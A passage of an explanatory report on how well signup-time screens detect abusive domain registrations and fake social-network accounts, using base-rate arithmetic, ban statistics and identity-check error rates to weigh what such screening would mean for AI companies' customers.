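The recall column is more informative. The two systems that target bulk buyers found most of the abuse in their test data. RegCheck, which was also meant to catch people who register a single suspicious name, found far less, at least by Netcraft's count. The registries also differ in how much abuse they have and how many names their staff can check, among other things, so the systems' targets may not fully explain the gap. But the gap is consistent with the estimate that Premadoma found only about a quarter of malicious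 names outside the big campaigns.

A registry can always raise recall by flagging more names. Maarten Bosteels of DNS Belgium says a stricter setting would find more abuse but would also produce many more false positives, leading to more human checks that aren't particularly useful.

### Why the true accuracy is hard to know

Blocklists miss much of the abuse even in campaigns that researchers have identified. In one .eu campaign, only 54% of the registrations ever appeared on a blocklist. In the campaign with 98 software-generated registrants, only 27% did. If a screen had flagged every name in that campaign, an evaluation against blocklists would have counted 73% of the flags as mistakes.

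Across all 20 campaigns, about 19% of registrations never appeared on a blocklist. Desmet's team checked unlisted names by hand and judged fewer than 1% of them to be false positives.

Vissers, Janssen and colleagues (2019) combined .eu registration and blocklist records with DNS traffic, the lookups that browsers and mail programs make when they use a name. They identified situations in which blocklist operators struggle to detect campaign registrations. *Identification of malicious domain names* (2019), a summary by the .eu registry EURid, concludes that the registry's prediction system finds more malicious registrations than blocklist providers do, and finds them sooner. EURid is describing its own system, but the campaign names missing from blocklists make the claim plausible.

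Missing labels tend to make precision look too low. Their effect on recall is harder to predict. If the blocklists miss malicious names more or less at random, measured recall will be about right. It will be too high if the names they miss are also hard to detect with a screen, such as one-off registrations by careful criminals.

About 96% of DNS Belgium's registrations had no label from either a manual check or a blocklist, and staff had used the old rules to help decide on the labels they did assign. Robberechts warns that this favours the rule-based system. A new model would get little credit for finding a kind of abuser the rules had always missed.

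Abuse reports also arrive late, so any cut-off date will mislabel some domains. SIDN's researchers typically count reports made within 30 days of registration. *DomainDynamics* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2025) describes an attacker who took over an expired domain, left it idle for about a year and then used it maliciously. A 30-day cut-off would have labeled that registration benign and counted a correct flag as an error.

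Accuracy is hardest to measure when a registry acts on its predictions, because blocked domains can't do the things that would put them on a blocklist. Suppose 100 of a month's registrations are malicious, and the registry's screen flags 70 of them, which it blocks before they can do anything. The other 30 send spam and end up on a blocklist. Scored against that blocklist, the screen appears to have missed every malicious domain and flagged 70 harmless ones. Its measured recall and precision are both zero, even though it stopped 70% of the abuse.

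Real systems don't reach this extreme, because registries act on only some flags and act too late on others, but the effect still occurs. Spooren and colleagues write that Premadoma contributed to the takedown of 58,966 registrations in 2018, during its operational evaluation. Van den Hout lists RegCheck's interaction with its own evaluation data as one reason to treat its recall as only a rough guide, and asks how much abuse the system prevented but doesn't give a number.

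A provider could measure accuracy more reliably by taking no action against a small random sample of flagged customers, though it would then knowingly allow some abuse. It could also have staff check a random sample of customers the screen didn't flag, as SIDN did with its 968 registrations. Checking unflagged customers seems much easier to defend, but the reviewers would still need a way to tell who is malicious.

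### Newer tests wait for more data

Two more recent evaluations have good features, but both use information from after registration.

SIDN Labs' *Detecting malicious .nl registrations using representation learning* describes an intern's attempt to predict abuse from the first DNS lookups for each new name, because malicious names might attract lookups from a different set of machines. The system learned from 259,317 registrations, of which Netcraft had reported 509. The test used 49,358 registrations from July 2024, including 66 malicious ones. The system flagged 33 names, of which 12 were malicious, for a recall of 18% and a precision of 36%.

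Even with some information about how people were using each name, the system missed more than four in five of the names Netcraft reported. For the malicious names it did find, it was on average 18 hours faster than Netcraft. The intern concludes that the system isn't accurate enough to use on its own but could add to RegCheck's evidence.

*DomainDynamics* reports a much higher score, with a detection rate of 82.58% at a false positive rate of 0.41%. Chiba and colleagues collected over 85,000 domains involved in malware and phishing over 18 months and tried to predict which names attackers would use within the next seven days. However, their system draws on a domain's history, including changes to its registrar and DNS records and the security certificates its owners obtained, and a new domain has almost none of this. The result is therefore better evidence for reassessing customers as their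 records grow than for judging them at signup.

### Fake accounts on social networks

The closest test on accounts comes from WeChat, China's largest social network. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan et al., 2019) presents Ianus, a system that looks for fake accounts using only registration data. WeChat ran it daily, and it flagged about 40% of new accounts. The company's security team checked flagged accounts manually and found that over 96% of the flags were correct.

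*Study of Wechat Sybil Detection* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version in more detail. (A "Sybil" is one of many fake accounts under the same control.) Much of what it reports would be familiar to a domain registry. Malicious accounts shared devices, Wi-Fi routers and phone-number prefixes. For 65% of them, the phone number and internet address indicated different locations, which was rare among normal accounts. Of the accounts created on iOS 8, an old version of the iPhone's software, 99% were malicious.

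The system compares accounts in pairs and adds points for each of 17 features they have in common. Two accounts get 2 points for the same device, 1.5 for the same Wi-Fi router and 1 for the same phone-number prefix, for example. If the total is above 3.5, the system links the two accounts. It then gives each account a score based on the weights W of all its links:

score = tanh(W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)

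The function tanh converts any positive number to a value between 0 and 1, and the system flags an account that scores above 0.75. Every link between accounts weighs more than 3.5, and tanh(3.5) is 0.998. With these settings, the system therefore flags any account that is linked to another because the two closely resemble each other.

That rule could catch some honest people. Suppose two housemates sign up on the same day over their home Wi-Fi, with the same versions of the app and phone software. They would get 1.5 points for the router, 1.5 for the internet address and 1 for the software, a total of 4.

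The researchers tested the system on 10.4 million registrations from one week in October 2017. About 5 million were malicious, according to labels from WeChat's owner, Tencent. Precision was about 96% and recall 50–60%. The researchers had set the weights and thresholds using the first day of that week, so a later test on 6.9 million registrations from five days in November was better evidence. In that test, precision was about 92% and recall about 70%.

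These results are strong, but precision was high in large part because nearly half of the new accounts were malicious. The October figures imply that about 2% of honest accounts, or around 16,000 a day, were wrongly flagged. That false positive rate is several times PREDATOR's.

WeChat later began using this system daily. Yang and colleagues estimate its precision there at 90–95%, based on appeals from banned users and spot checks by staff. Appeals undercount wrongful bans because some wrongly banned people won't appeal. The researchers say they can't calculate recall for the deployed system because nobody knows how many of the millions of new accounts are malicious.

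Tencent's labels came from user reports, sample audits and models that analyze account activity after signup. The test therefore measured how well registration data predicted the results of WeChat's later checks. An AI company would be running the same kind of test if it compared its signup predictions with its own bans.

The WeChat systems detect accounts that attackers registered in bulk for purposes such as fraud and gambling. The attackers' automated tools left the same traces on many accounts. Fake accounts are abused often enough to make detecting them useful, but the systems don't predict what a real person with one account intends to do.

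*Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) describes a system that Facebook researchers designed to catch fake accounts that had evaded the company's registration-time classifiers. The system uses data on whom a new user tries to befriend and who accepts, and it needs about 15 to 20 friend requests to classify the user accurately. A later method, described in *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (Breuer, 2023), uses friend requests that nobody has answered yet, so it can classify a typical new fake account before that account has made a friend.

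WeChat has a similar problem with accounts that behave normally for a while before they attack. Muses, a system presented at the security conference ACSAC, detects them from subtle behaviour in this early period. Among about 440,000 accounts, it found over 82% of the ones that later attacked, with a precision of 90%.

A WeChat-style screen might find accounts like the 24,000 in Anthropic's distillation case at signup, if the people behind them reused devices, networks or payment details. With a lone customer, an AI company would have to wait for the first prompt, which is its closest equivalent to a first friend request.

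## What does the rarity of misuse do to a signup flag?

WeChat's flags were right more than nine times in ten largely because about half of the new accounts were malicious. If a company ran the same screen where misuse was rare, most flagged customers would be honest. To predict how often its flags will be right, a provider needs to know the base rate of misuse as well as the screen's recall and false positive rate.

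### Calculating precision

Bayes' rule combines the three numbers. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Malicious registrations are a share b of the total and the screen flags a share r of them, so correct flags make up r × b of all registrations. Benign registrations are the remaining 1 − b and the screen flags a share f of those, so wrong flags make up f × (1 − b). Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

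precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × r / f

For PREDATOR, r / f is 0.70 / 0.0035, or 200. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a name is malicious by 200, whatever they were before. If 1 name in 10 is malicious, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to about 22:1. If 1 name in 10,000 is malicious, a flag raises them to only about 1:50.

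This table applies PREDATOR's published accuracy to one million registrations at different base rates:

| Base rate | Malicious | Caught | Benign but flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 200,000 | 140,000 | 2,800 | 98% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 70,000 | 3,150 | 96% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,465 | 67% |
| 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,050 | 3,495 | 23% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 | 70 | 3,500 | 2% |

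The number of benign registrations flagged hardly changes from top to bottom, because nearly all registrations are benign in most of these cases. The number of malicious registrations caught falls from 140,000 to 70. Precision drops below half once fewer than about 1 registration in 200 is malicious.

Rarity also explains part of RegCheck's poor score at .nl. Netcraft reported only 0.13% of the names in the 2023 evaluation. At that base rate, PREDATOR's accuracy would give a precision of about 21%. RegCheck's precision was 2%, so by this measure it was also a weaker screen than PREDATOR.

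### One million new accounts

Suppose an AI company opens a million accounts, 100 of them for people who will misuse the model, and its signup screen is as accurate as PREDATOR.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misusers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Honest customers | 3,500 | 996,400 | 999,900 |
| Total | 3,570 | 996,430 | 1,000,000 |

The screen catches 70 misusers and misses 30. It also flags about 3,500 honest customers, so only about 2% of its flags are right. If the company refused everyone with a flag, it would turn away about 50 honest customers for each misuser it stopped.

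A flagged customer is still almost 200 times as likely to be a misuser as the average new customer, and the company has narrowed a million accounts down to 3,570. That could help the company decide which accounts to watch more closely, but it is weak grounds for treating any one flagged customer as a criminal.

For half of its flags to be right, the company would have to flag only 70 honest customers instead of 3,500, while still catching as many misusers. That is a false positive rate of about 1 in 14,000, one-fiftieth of PREDATOR's.

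### How many new domains are malicious?

Published base rates for new domains range from 0.15% to a projected 20%. The lowest is van den Hout's .nl figure, which includes only names that Netcraft reports within 30 days.

The highest estimate of misuse comes from *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* by Interisle (2026), a consulting group. Of the 84,961,989 names registered under generic domain endings in 2025, 8,496,811 (10%) had appeared on a blocklist by 18 May 2026. Interisle considers about 98% of those malicious registrations and the rest legitimate names that criminals took over.

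Interisle gets from 10% to 20% in two steps. It first adds another 2% of the year's registrations for names that will reach a blocklist later in 2026, which brings the total to 10.1 million. Some criminals leave a name unused for months because blocklist operators are less suspicious of older names. Interisle then adds two-thirds of that total for names the blocklists miss, which brings it to 16.8 million.

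The 2% figure looks conservative. It amounts to about 1.7 million names, whereas 2.32 million names from 2024 were added to blocklists between June and December 2025. The two-thirds figure is much less reliable, because Interisle takes it from the ICANN study of registration batches described earlier, which had little evidence against most of the extra names.

Even the 10% figure is disputed. Christian Dawson, who runs the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, argues in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* that being on a blocklist doesn't show that a domain should be suspended. An email provider can block a domain on moderate suspicion because a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, but suspending the domain takes down every website and mailbox that uses it. Dawson also objects that Interisle counts names that blocklist operators haven't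 linked to any specific type of abuse, and that two lists, Spamhaus and SURBL, supply most of the data.

Dawson also objects that some companies let thousands of users set up sites under a single domain, so one bad user can put the whole domain on a blocklist even if its owner is honest. This is a good reason not to suspend such a domain, but it probably has little effect on the 10% figure, since Interisle counts each of these domains only once.

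Interisle defends its choice of blocklists by saying that they have very low false positive rates, that companies and governments use them widely, and that owners can appeal a listing. It counts a name as maliciously registered if a blocklist added it within 90 days of registration, because newer names have rarely had time to be hacked. For older names, it looks for other evidence, such as a bank's brand in the name or signs that the name was registered in a batch. Interisle also says many of the names without a specific label are used for investment scams, fake shops and other fraud, for which blocklist operators have no standard categories.

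*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains (2026)* covers about 1.52 million domains that first appeared as malicious between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security scanners. Attackers had created 89.3% of them. The study classed the other 10.7% as compromised, mainly because they were long-established. Interisle's 98% is compatible with this result because Interisle counted only names registered in 2025, which leaves out most compromised domains.

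Much of the disagreement is therefore about what a registry should do with these names, and less of it is about whether their buyers were honest. But the base rate depends heavily on the definition of misuse. The NetBeacon Institute counts only phishing and malware, and its sources listed 375,311 domains in 2025, while Interisle's listed 14,855,456. Even if all 375,311 were new generic names, they would be 0.44% of the year's registrations. With PREDATOR's accuracy, precision would be 96% at Interisle's base rate and at most 47% at NetBeacon's.

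About 10% seems a reasonable estimate of the rate of misuse among domains with generic endings if the screen is meant to catch fraud and spam as well as phishing. That estimate is far too high for a screen aimed only at phishing and malware.

The .nl figure is low partly because it uses a single source of reports and a 30-day limit. In the VirusTotal study, the median attack domain was 60 days old when a scanner first flagged it, so a 30-day limit would have missed more than half of them. SIDN's staff judged 5% of a random sample malicious.

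Misuse rates also differ between domain endings and registrars. Interisle classed 4.9% of new .com names as malicious, compared with 34.6% for .top and 62.8% for .mobi. At one registrar, 88% of new names ended up on a blocklist. An AI company's base rate may vary a lot too, for example between free consumer accounts and business customers. If so, a company-wide average would be misleading for both.

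### How a rising base rate hid Premadoma's errors

Premadoma's false positive rate at .eu rose more than ninefold in daily use, but its precision fell only moderately because the base rate also changed. Precision alone therefore made the screen look steadier than it was.

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the base rate that each set of results implies. With p for precision:

b / (1 − b) = f·p / (r·(1 − p))

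| | Past data | Daily use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall (r) | 66.23% | 85.51% |
| False positive rate (f) | 0.30% | 2.86% |
| Precision (p) | 84.57% | 72.04% |
| Implied base rate (b) | 2.4% | 7.9% |
| Increase in odds from a flag (r / f) | 221 times | 30 times |

The base rate more than tripled, which made up for most of the extra false positives. If it had stayed at 2.4%, precision in daily use would have fallen to about 43%, so most flagged names would have counted as benign.

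The last row of the table is a better measure of how informative a flag was about a registration, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. By that measure, a flag was about a seventh as informative in daily use as in the tests. Incomplete blocklists may account for some of the drop.

An AI company that tests a screen during a wave of fake signups will measure higher precision than it gets after the wave has passed, even if the screen works exactly as before. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a screen as accurate as Premadoma in daily use would be correct in about 1 of every 335 flags.

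### What bans reveal about AI accounts

AI companies publish some counts of the accounts they ban. Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
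| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jul – Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| Jan – Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Jul – Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| Jan – Jun 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These counts don't give a base rate, because Anthropic doesn't report alongside them how many accounts people opened, but they suggest that bannable behaviour is fairly common. For 11.4 million bans to be less than 1% of signups, people would have had to open more than 1.1 billion Claude accounts in six months. Some of the banned accounts were presumably opened earlier, but Anthropic probably still bans more than 1% of new accounts eventually.

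Revenue figures also suggest that misuse is rare. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke the company's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate comes from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. Their share of accounts could be quite different, since one heavy user can bring in as much revenue as thousands of light ones.

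Neither number measures serious misuse. Anthropic can ban someone for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Anthropic's totals aren't broken down by reason, so a student in such a country who wants homework help counts the same as someone planning an attack.

The totals also count accounts instead of people. Anthropic describes resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts to sell access to Claude where the company doesn't offer it. One network had more than 20,000 accounts. These resellers replace accounts as Anthropic bans them, so better detection may lead to more bans.

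A rise in bans can also reflect better detection. Bans rose about eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and it's hard to believe that the share of customers with bad intentions rose nearly that much. The totals also leave out misusers who are never caught.

Reversals are an equally rough guide to mistakes. The 42,000 reversed bans are 0.37% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but most banned users didn't appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The success rate of appeals more than tripled in that half-year, which could mean Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously.

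Anthropic publishes separate numbers for one serious category, child sexual exploitation. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases. More than 12,600 of them came from matching uploaded files against known abuse material. Even if every report had concerned a different banned account, those accounts would make up only 0.13% of the bans.

### Common abuse and rare catastrophe

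A signup screen could perform well against fraud and bulk resale and still be almost useless for finding someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The next table shows this for 100 million new accounts, again using PREDATOR's accuracy. Both base rates are assumptions. The 5% rate for common abuse is in line with the domain and revenue figures, but the 1 in a million rate for catastrophic misuse only illustrates a very rare event.

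| | Common abuse | Catastrophic misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed base rate | 5% | 1 in a million |
| Misusers | 5,000,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 3,500,000 | 70 |
| Missed | 1,500,000 | 30 |
| Other customers flagged | 332,500 | 350,000 |
| Precision | 91% | 0.02% |

A flag for common abuse would be correct about 10 times in 11. A company could reasonably use it to ask for more proof of identity, though that would inconvenience hundreds of thousands of honest people. A flag for catastrophic misuse would be correct about once in 5,000 times.

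In practice, one screen might have to catch both common abusers and the most dangerous customers, which is worse. Suppose it catches common abusers as in the first column and also catches 70 of the 100 most dangerous customers. It would flag over 3.8 million accounts, and about 1 in 55,000 of those would belong to someone planning a catastrophe. The company could still truthfully report that 91% of its flags were correct.

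The assumed recall of 70% is also generous for catastrophic misuse, because a person with one account shows no signs of bulk buying. A screen with Premadoma's recall outside the big campaigns, roughly a quarter, and its false positive rate of 0.30% would catch about 25 of the 100 dangerous customers and flag 300,000 other people.

A provider would also struggle to measure its recall. Registries could train and test their screens on thousands of known malicious domains, but an AI company may know of only a handful of customers who attempted something catastrophic. If its screen flagged four out of five such customers, the measured recall would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to over 99%.

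## What happens to honest people who are flagged?

Registries rarely refuse a flagged buyer outright. They usually ask for proof of identity, and they keep the domain name out of service or disconnect it if the buyer doesn't provide it. An honest buyer who answers promptly should keep the name. But many people never answer, and some who do will fail the check even though their documents are genuine.

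### Holding a name back

At .eu and .be, a suspicious name doesn't work until the buyer passes a check, a practice called delayed delegation. *.eu, .ευ & .ею and DNS Abuse* (Janssen, 2023), written by the .eu registry's general manager, describes the steps at .eu. The buyer's order goes through as usual. Before the registry publishes the name to its nameservers, it runs its prediction system, now called APEWS. If the system finds nothing suspicious, the name goes live. Otherwise the registry holds the name back and starts checking the buyer's details.

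According to EURid's *Data Quality*, a held name has the status "Server Hold", which means the buyer has registered it but no website or email address that uses it will work. To release it, the buyer logs in to EURid's platform and verifies their details. According to EURid's annual report for 2024, they can do this with an official EU electronic identity, a check on a bank account or credit card, or a text message combined with a scan of an identity document. If the buyer provides no valid identification, EURid suspends the name for six months and then withdraws it. Six months after that, anyone can register it.

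DNS Belgium works in much the same way. It once asked for proof only when a registration looked suspicious, but according to *Identity verification for .be domains*, from the hosting company TransIP, it now also asks when a customer's details may be incorrect or incomplete. The Estonian Internet Foundation describes a similar scheme at the Swiss registry, SWITCH.

SIDN's staff review RegCheck's flags before SIDN acts on them. In the 2023 evaluation that van den Hout reported, analysts dismissed about 80% of the flags as low-risk, so most flagged customers probably never knew they had been flagged.

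If the analysts are concerned, they ask the registrant for proof of identity. SIDN's *Verification of registration data* explains that several staff members help decide whether to start an investigation. SIDN emails both the registrant and the registrar, and writes again if it gets no answer within two days. After three working days without proof, it can disconnect the domain name, but the registrant still holds the registration. SIDN then warns that it intends to cancel the registration and explains how to prevent that.

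A .nl name can work during the three working days SIDN waits for a reply, so an honest owner who replies in time loses no service. But a phishing site can do its damage in that time. An honest owner who is on holiday or rarely checks the address they registered with may also miss the deadline. Disconnecting a working name can hurt them more than delaying a new one, because their customers may already depend on it.

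### How much does a request cost?

SIDN and DNS Belgium developed their software together but disagree about how many honest people it is acceptable to flag. SIDN wants few false positives because it has to be able to justify each identity request. DNS Belgium wants to find as many suspicious registrations as possible before they go live. Maarten Bosteels told SIDN Labs that 200 identity requests would be a good trade-off if they prevented 20 malicious registrations.

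That means asking nine honest people for proof of identity for every malicious registration stopped. The policy is worthwhile if stopping one malicious registration does more good than nine unnecessary requests do harm. If each request takes ten minutes, honest buyers spend a total of an hour and a half per malicious registration stopped, which is a tiny harm compared with that of a phishing site. Janssen takes a similar view of false positives at .eu, where the registrant has to make "a little extra effort".

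SIDN's policy makes more sense if a request harms innocent people in ways beyond taking up their time. An innocent person who receives one is treated as a suspect and may have to hand over sensitive documents, and some people will give up the domain name instead.

The ratio could also be much worse than nine to one. Thomas Daniels, a researcher at DNS Belgium, says that blocking roughly 30% of registrations would catch 80% of the fraudulent ones. The registry can adjust how strict the system is, so it doesn't have to use this setting. If it did, about 300 buyers a day would have to identify themselves, since .be gets about 1,000 new names a day. If 2% of new names were malicious, the system would hold 16 malicious names and 284 honest ones each day, or about 18 honest buyers for each malicious one.

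### How many people pass the check?

The registries' figures for completed checks give a minimum for the number of honest people they flagged, though only a rough one, because a criminal with a stolen identity might also pass. The .nl figures below cover the procedures that RegCheck's flags led to in 2023. SIDN can disconnect a name under Article 18 of its terms and cancel the registration under Article 16.

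| Procedure | Asked to verify | Verified | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .nl, Article 16, domains | 1,100 | 56 | 5% |
| .nl, Article 16, registrants | 258 | 10 | 4% |
| .nl, Article 18, domains | 390 | 28 | 7% |
| .nl, Article 18, registrants | 208 | 12 | 6% |
| .be, first year of checks, registrants | over 1,500 | about 400 | 27% |

The .be figures come from DNS Belgium's *1 year Registrant Verification* (2021). Under its old rules, the registry selected about 1% of new registrations for verification. Only 35% of the people it contacted replied. A quarter of the names it had blocked eventually went live.

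The lower rates at .nl may mean that SIDN's analysts had already cleared most of the honest people, which fits with how many flags they dismissed. But the rates would also be lower if honest .nl customers found it harder to respond, for example because of the short deadline. The totals aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

EURid's system identified more than 56,000 suspicious registrations in 2025, and nearly 30,000 domains were suspended after verification (EURid, 2026). Some owners of the other 26,000 or so presumably passed the check, while EURid may have cleared other names without asking the owner for verification or still been waiting for an answer, so the names that weren't suspended aren't necessarily false positives.

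The quarterly figures for 2024 add up to 57,513 flagged names and 21,848 suspensions. Flags fell slightly from the year before, while suspensions rose by more than a third. Either more owners failed to verify or EURid followed up more of its flags. The 2024 flags equal about 8% of that year's new registrations, though some may be for older names.

EURid (2025) says its automated checks have reduced the number of legitimate names suspended by mistake, but gives no count. The number of names it reinstates after a successful check would be more useful if EURid broke it down by how long each owner waited.

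### Why silence doesn't prove guilt

DNS Belgium says that people who don't respond to an identity request are difficult to judge, because some probably have bad intentions and others are negligent. People who refuse often say they want to protect their privacy.

Bosteels' trade-off shows how misleading a failure to verify could be. Suppose 200 requests go to 20 malicious registrants and 180 honest ones, and 27% verify, as in the first year at .be. Then 54 people verify and 146 don't. Even if all 20 malicious registrants are among those 146, the other 126 (86%) are honest. The real share of honest people may be much lower, since Bosteels was describing a ratio the registry would accept, not one it had measured.

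A much larger experiment in 2014 suggests the same thing. New ICANN rules required registrars to verify customers' contact details, which most did by emailing a link. If a customer didn't confirm, the registrar had to suspend the domain. Domain Name Wire (2014) reports that registrars suspended at least 800,000 domains in less than six months. According to Domain Incite's *A million domains taken down by email checks*, Elliot Noss, head of the registrar Tucows, implied that most belonged to innocent people, such as customers who had changed their email address. Healthcare sites and community groups were among those that went offline.

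Noss was arguing against the rule and had no independent count of innocent customers, but his estimate is plausible because the emails weren't limited to suspicious customers. When nearly everyone who gets a request is honest, most of those who ignore it will be honest too. Silence from a customer the registry has already flagged is stronger evidence of dishonesty, but how much stronger depends on how often the flags are right.

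### Who is likely to be flagged by mistake?

The published false positive rates are averages, so they don't show whether some kinds of honest customer get flagged more than others. The signals themselves suggest several groups at risk:

- **People with unusual details.** Some people really are called John Smith. A person who has just moved abroad may enter a city and country that don't seem to match, and a new company may not yet appear in a business register.
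- **People who protect their privacy.** Someone who gives as little information as possible can look like someone with something to hide. SIDN has banned registrations through privacy services since October 2023, so those customers now have to reveal who controls the name.
- **Customers of a registrar with a bad reputation.** A cheap registrar may attract both spammers and small businesses. The businesses inherit part of the spammers' score.
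- **People without the right documents.** EURid offers its identity service to residents of the European Union and European Economic Area, and warns that some methods aren't available in every country.

Unlike people with unusual details, people without accepted documents can't clear up a mistaken flag by proving who they are.

### Unequal errors in identity checks

Even people with valid documents often fail identity checks. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products with 3,991 people in the United States. For each product, participants photographed their identity cards and took selfies with their own phones. All of them were genuine, so every rejection was a mistake.

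| Product (code name) | Genuine people rejected | Difference between groups beyond the error margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Fewer rejections of Asian American and Pacific Islander participants |
| Dingo | 15.8% | More rejections of Black participants and those with darker skin |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | Poor performance overall |

The researchers calculated how far a group's rejection rate could differ from the average by chance, allowing for the number of groups they compared. They called a product inequitable if any group fell outside that range. This test is cautious and could miss smaller differences, especially in small groups.

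How often genuine people are rejected therefore depends heavily on the product. The best one rejected about 1 in 10 and showed no clear difference by age, gender, race or skin tone, while the worst rejected more than half.

These rates may overstate how many people would never pass. Participants weren't told whether a product had accepted them, so they couldn't retake a bad photo after a rejection. But the study left out people who abandoned it midway for technical or personal reasons, and some of them would probably have struggled with a real check. It also tested mainly American identity cards, so it doesn't show how well the products would work for an AI company's customers worldwide.

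The study measured unequal errors in identity checks but not in signup flags. If the same people are more likely both to be flagged and to fail the check, the two errors compound.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A company can make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires them, but it must then let the person ask for human review and contest the result.

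A score can itself count as an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled that a score from the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA was such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to offer a contract (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons). Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* explains that the credit agency then has to comply with Article 22, even though the lender makes the final choice. An outside company that sells fraud scores to an AI provider could be in a similar position.

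By this reasoning, adding an employee who always follows the score wouldn't help much. SIDN's analysts did more than that, since they rejected four out of five flags. EURid's hold seems more open to legal challenge because the system suspends a flagged name at once. But a short delay to a new name may not have a "similarly significant" effect on the buyer.

SIDN's *Privacy Policy Evaluation Registration Checker (RegCheck)* (June 2025) reviews RegCheck's use of personal data. In it, SIDN's Privacy Board concludes that the security of .nl justifies the loss of privacy. SIDN uses five years of registrants' details and ten years of domain names. Either staff or RegCheck itself can start an identity check, and staff then check any evidence the registrant sends.

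That last safeguard only helps people who reply. If RegCheck opens a case and the registrant misses the email, the deadline may pass before a person has examined the evidence. The board doesn't discuss this possibility, Article 22 or RegCheck's error rates, all of which are relevant to whether the system is proportionate.

The rules could still change. The European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to this change but reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft from EU member states dropped it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their position in October 2026 and next have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

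Another EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, pushes registries to check registration data more. Article 28 requires the data to be accurate and complete, including at least the registrant's name, email address and phone number, and registries must publish how they verify it. Nosyk and colleagues say the European rules require verifying at least one contact method. A registry could meet that part by confirming that an email address works, so the directive doesn't require it to predict who is malicious. Article 28 also applies only to domain registrations and doesn't require AI companies to identify their customers.

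### What a mistaken flag would cost an AI customer

The case for a short check at signup is fairly strong. Most people can provide a document and spare a few minutes, and a delay before they start disrupts them less than a ban after they have come to depend on the service. Many domain owners also accept the idea. In SIDN's *Registrants in favour of registration data verification*, more than 83% of the panel members who responded supported better verification and 5% opposed it.

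In a survey, 17% of respondents said verification requirements could deter them from registering a name. The Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, however, concludes that registration controls reduce abuse "without deterring legitimate users". The research behind it was designed to explain where abuse occurs, so it's better evidence about criminals than about honest people who gave up. The survey isn't decisive either, since it measured only what people said they might do.

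The harm is much greater for someone who can't pass an identity check. In the previous section's example of a million new accounts, the screen catches 70 misusers and flags 3,500 honest customers. If the company asked all of those customers for identification and each had one attempt, the best product in the American study would reject about 370 of them and the worst about 1,860. Retries would lower those numbers, but without an alternative to the check, the company could still turn away more honest people than misusers.

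A refused domain buyer can usually register a similar name under another ending the same day. A refused AI customer can try another provider too, but may not find an equivalent model. A security researcher might lose the best tool for finding a software flaw, and a student might go without help that classmates get. A small firm might have to rebuild a product around a different model. If several providers used the same identity-checking company, one faulty check could shut a person out of all of them.

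Identity documents create a further risk because an AI account can link them to a person's private questions about their health, finances or legal problems. A domain registration links a person to a name they chose to publish. If the AI provider stored documents with account records, a leak could expose both. One member of SIDN's panel suggested a system that confirms a person's details without sharing them with the provider. Deleting the documents quickly would also help. The American study required its vendors to delete participants' data within 24 hours.

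Some people will still fail for reasons that no document can fix, so they need a way to appeal to a person. Anthropic has reversed some bans on appeal, which shows that a second review can find mistakes. An appeal at signup is harder to judge because the customer has no record of honest use. The reviewer would need to accept other evidence, such as a letter from a university or a call to a company's published phone number. Companies that hide their risk factors from attackers can still tell a customer which detail they couldn't confirm and what evidence would confirm it.

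## How do attackers get past signup checks?

Attackers can get past a registration screen by making a bulk purchase look like many small ones, or by using a domain that somebody else registered. With online accounts, they can also pay a merchant who has already passed the checks. Each method takes money or effort, which matters far more to someone who needs thousands of domains or accounts than to someone who needs one.

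### How abusers adapted at .eu

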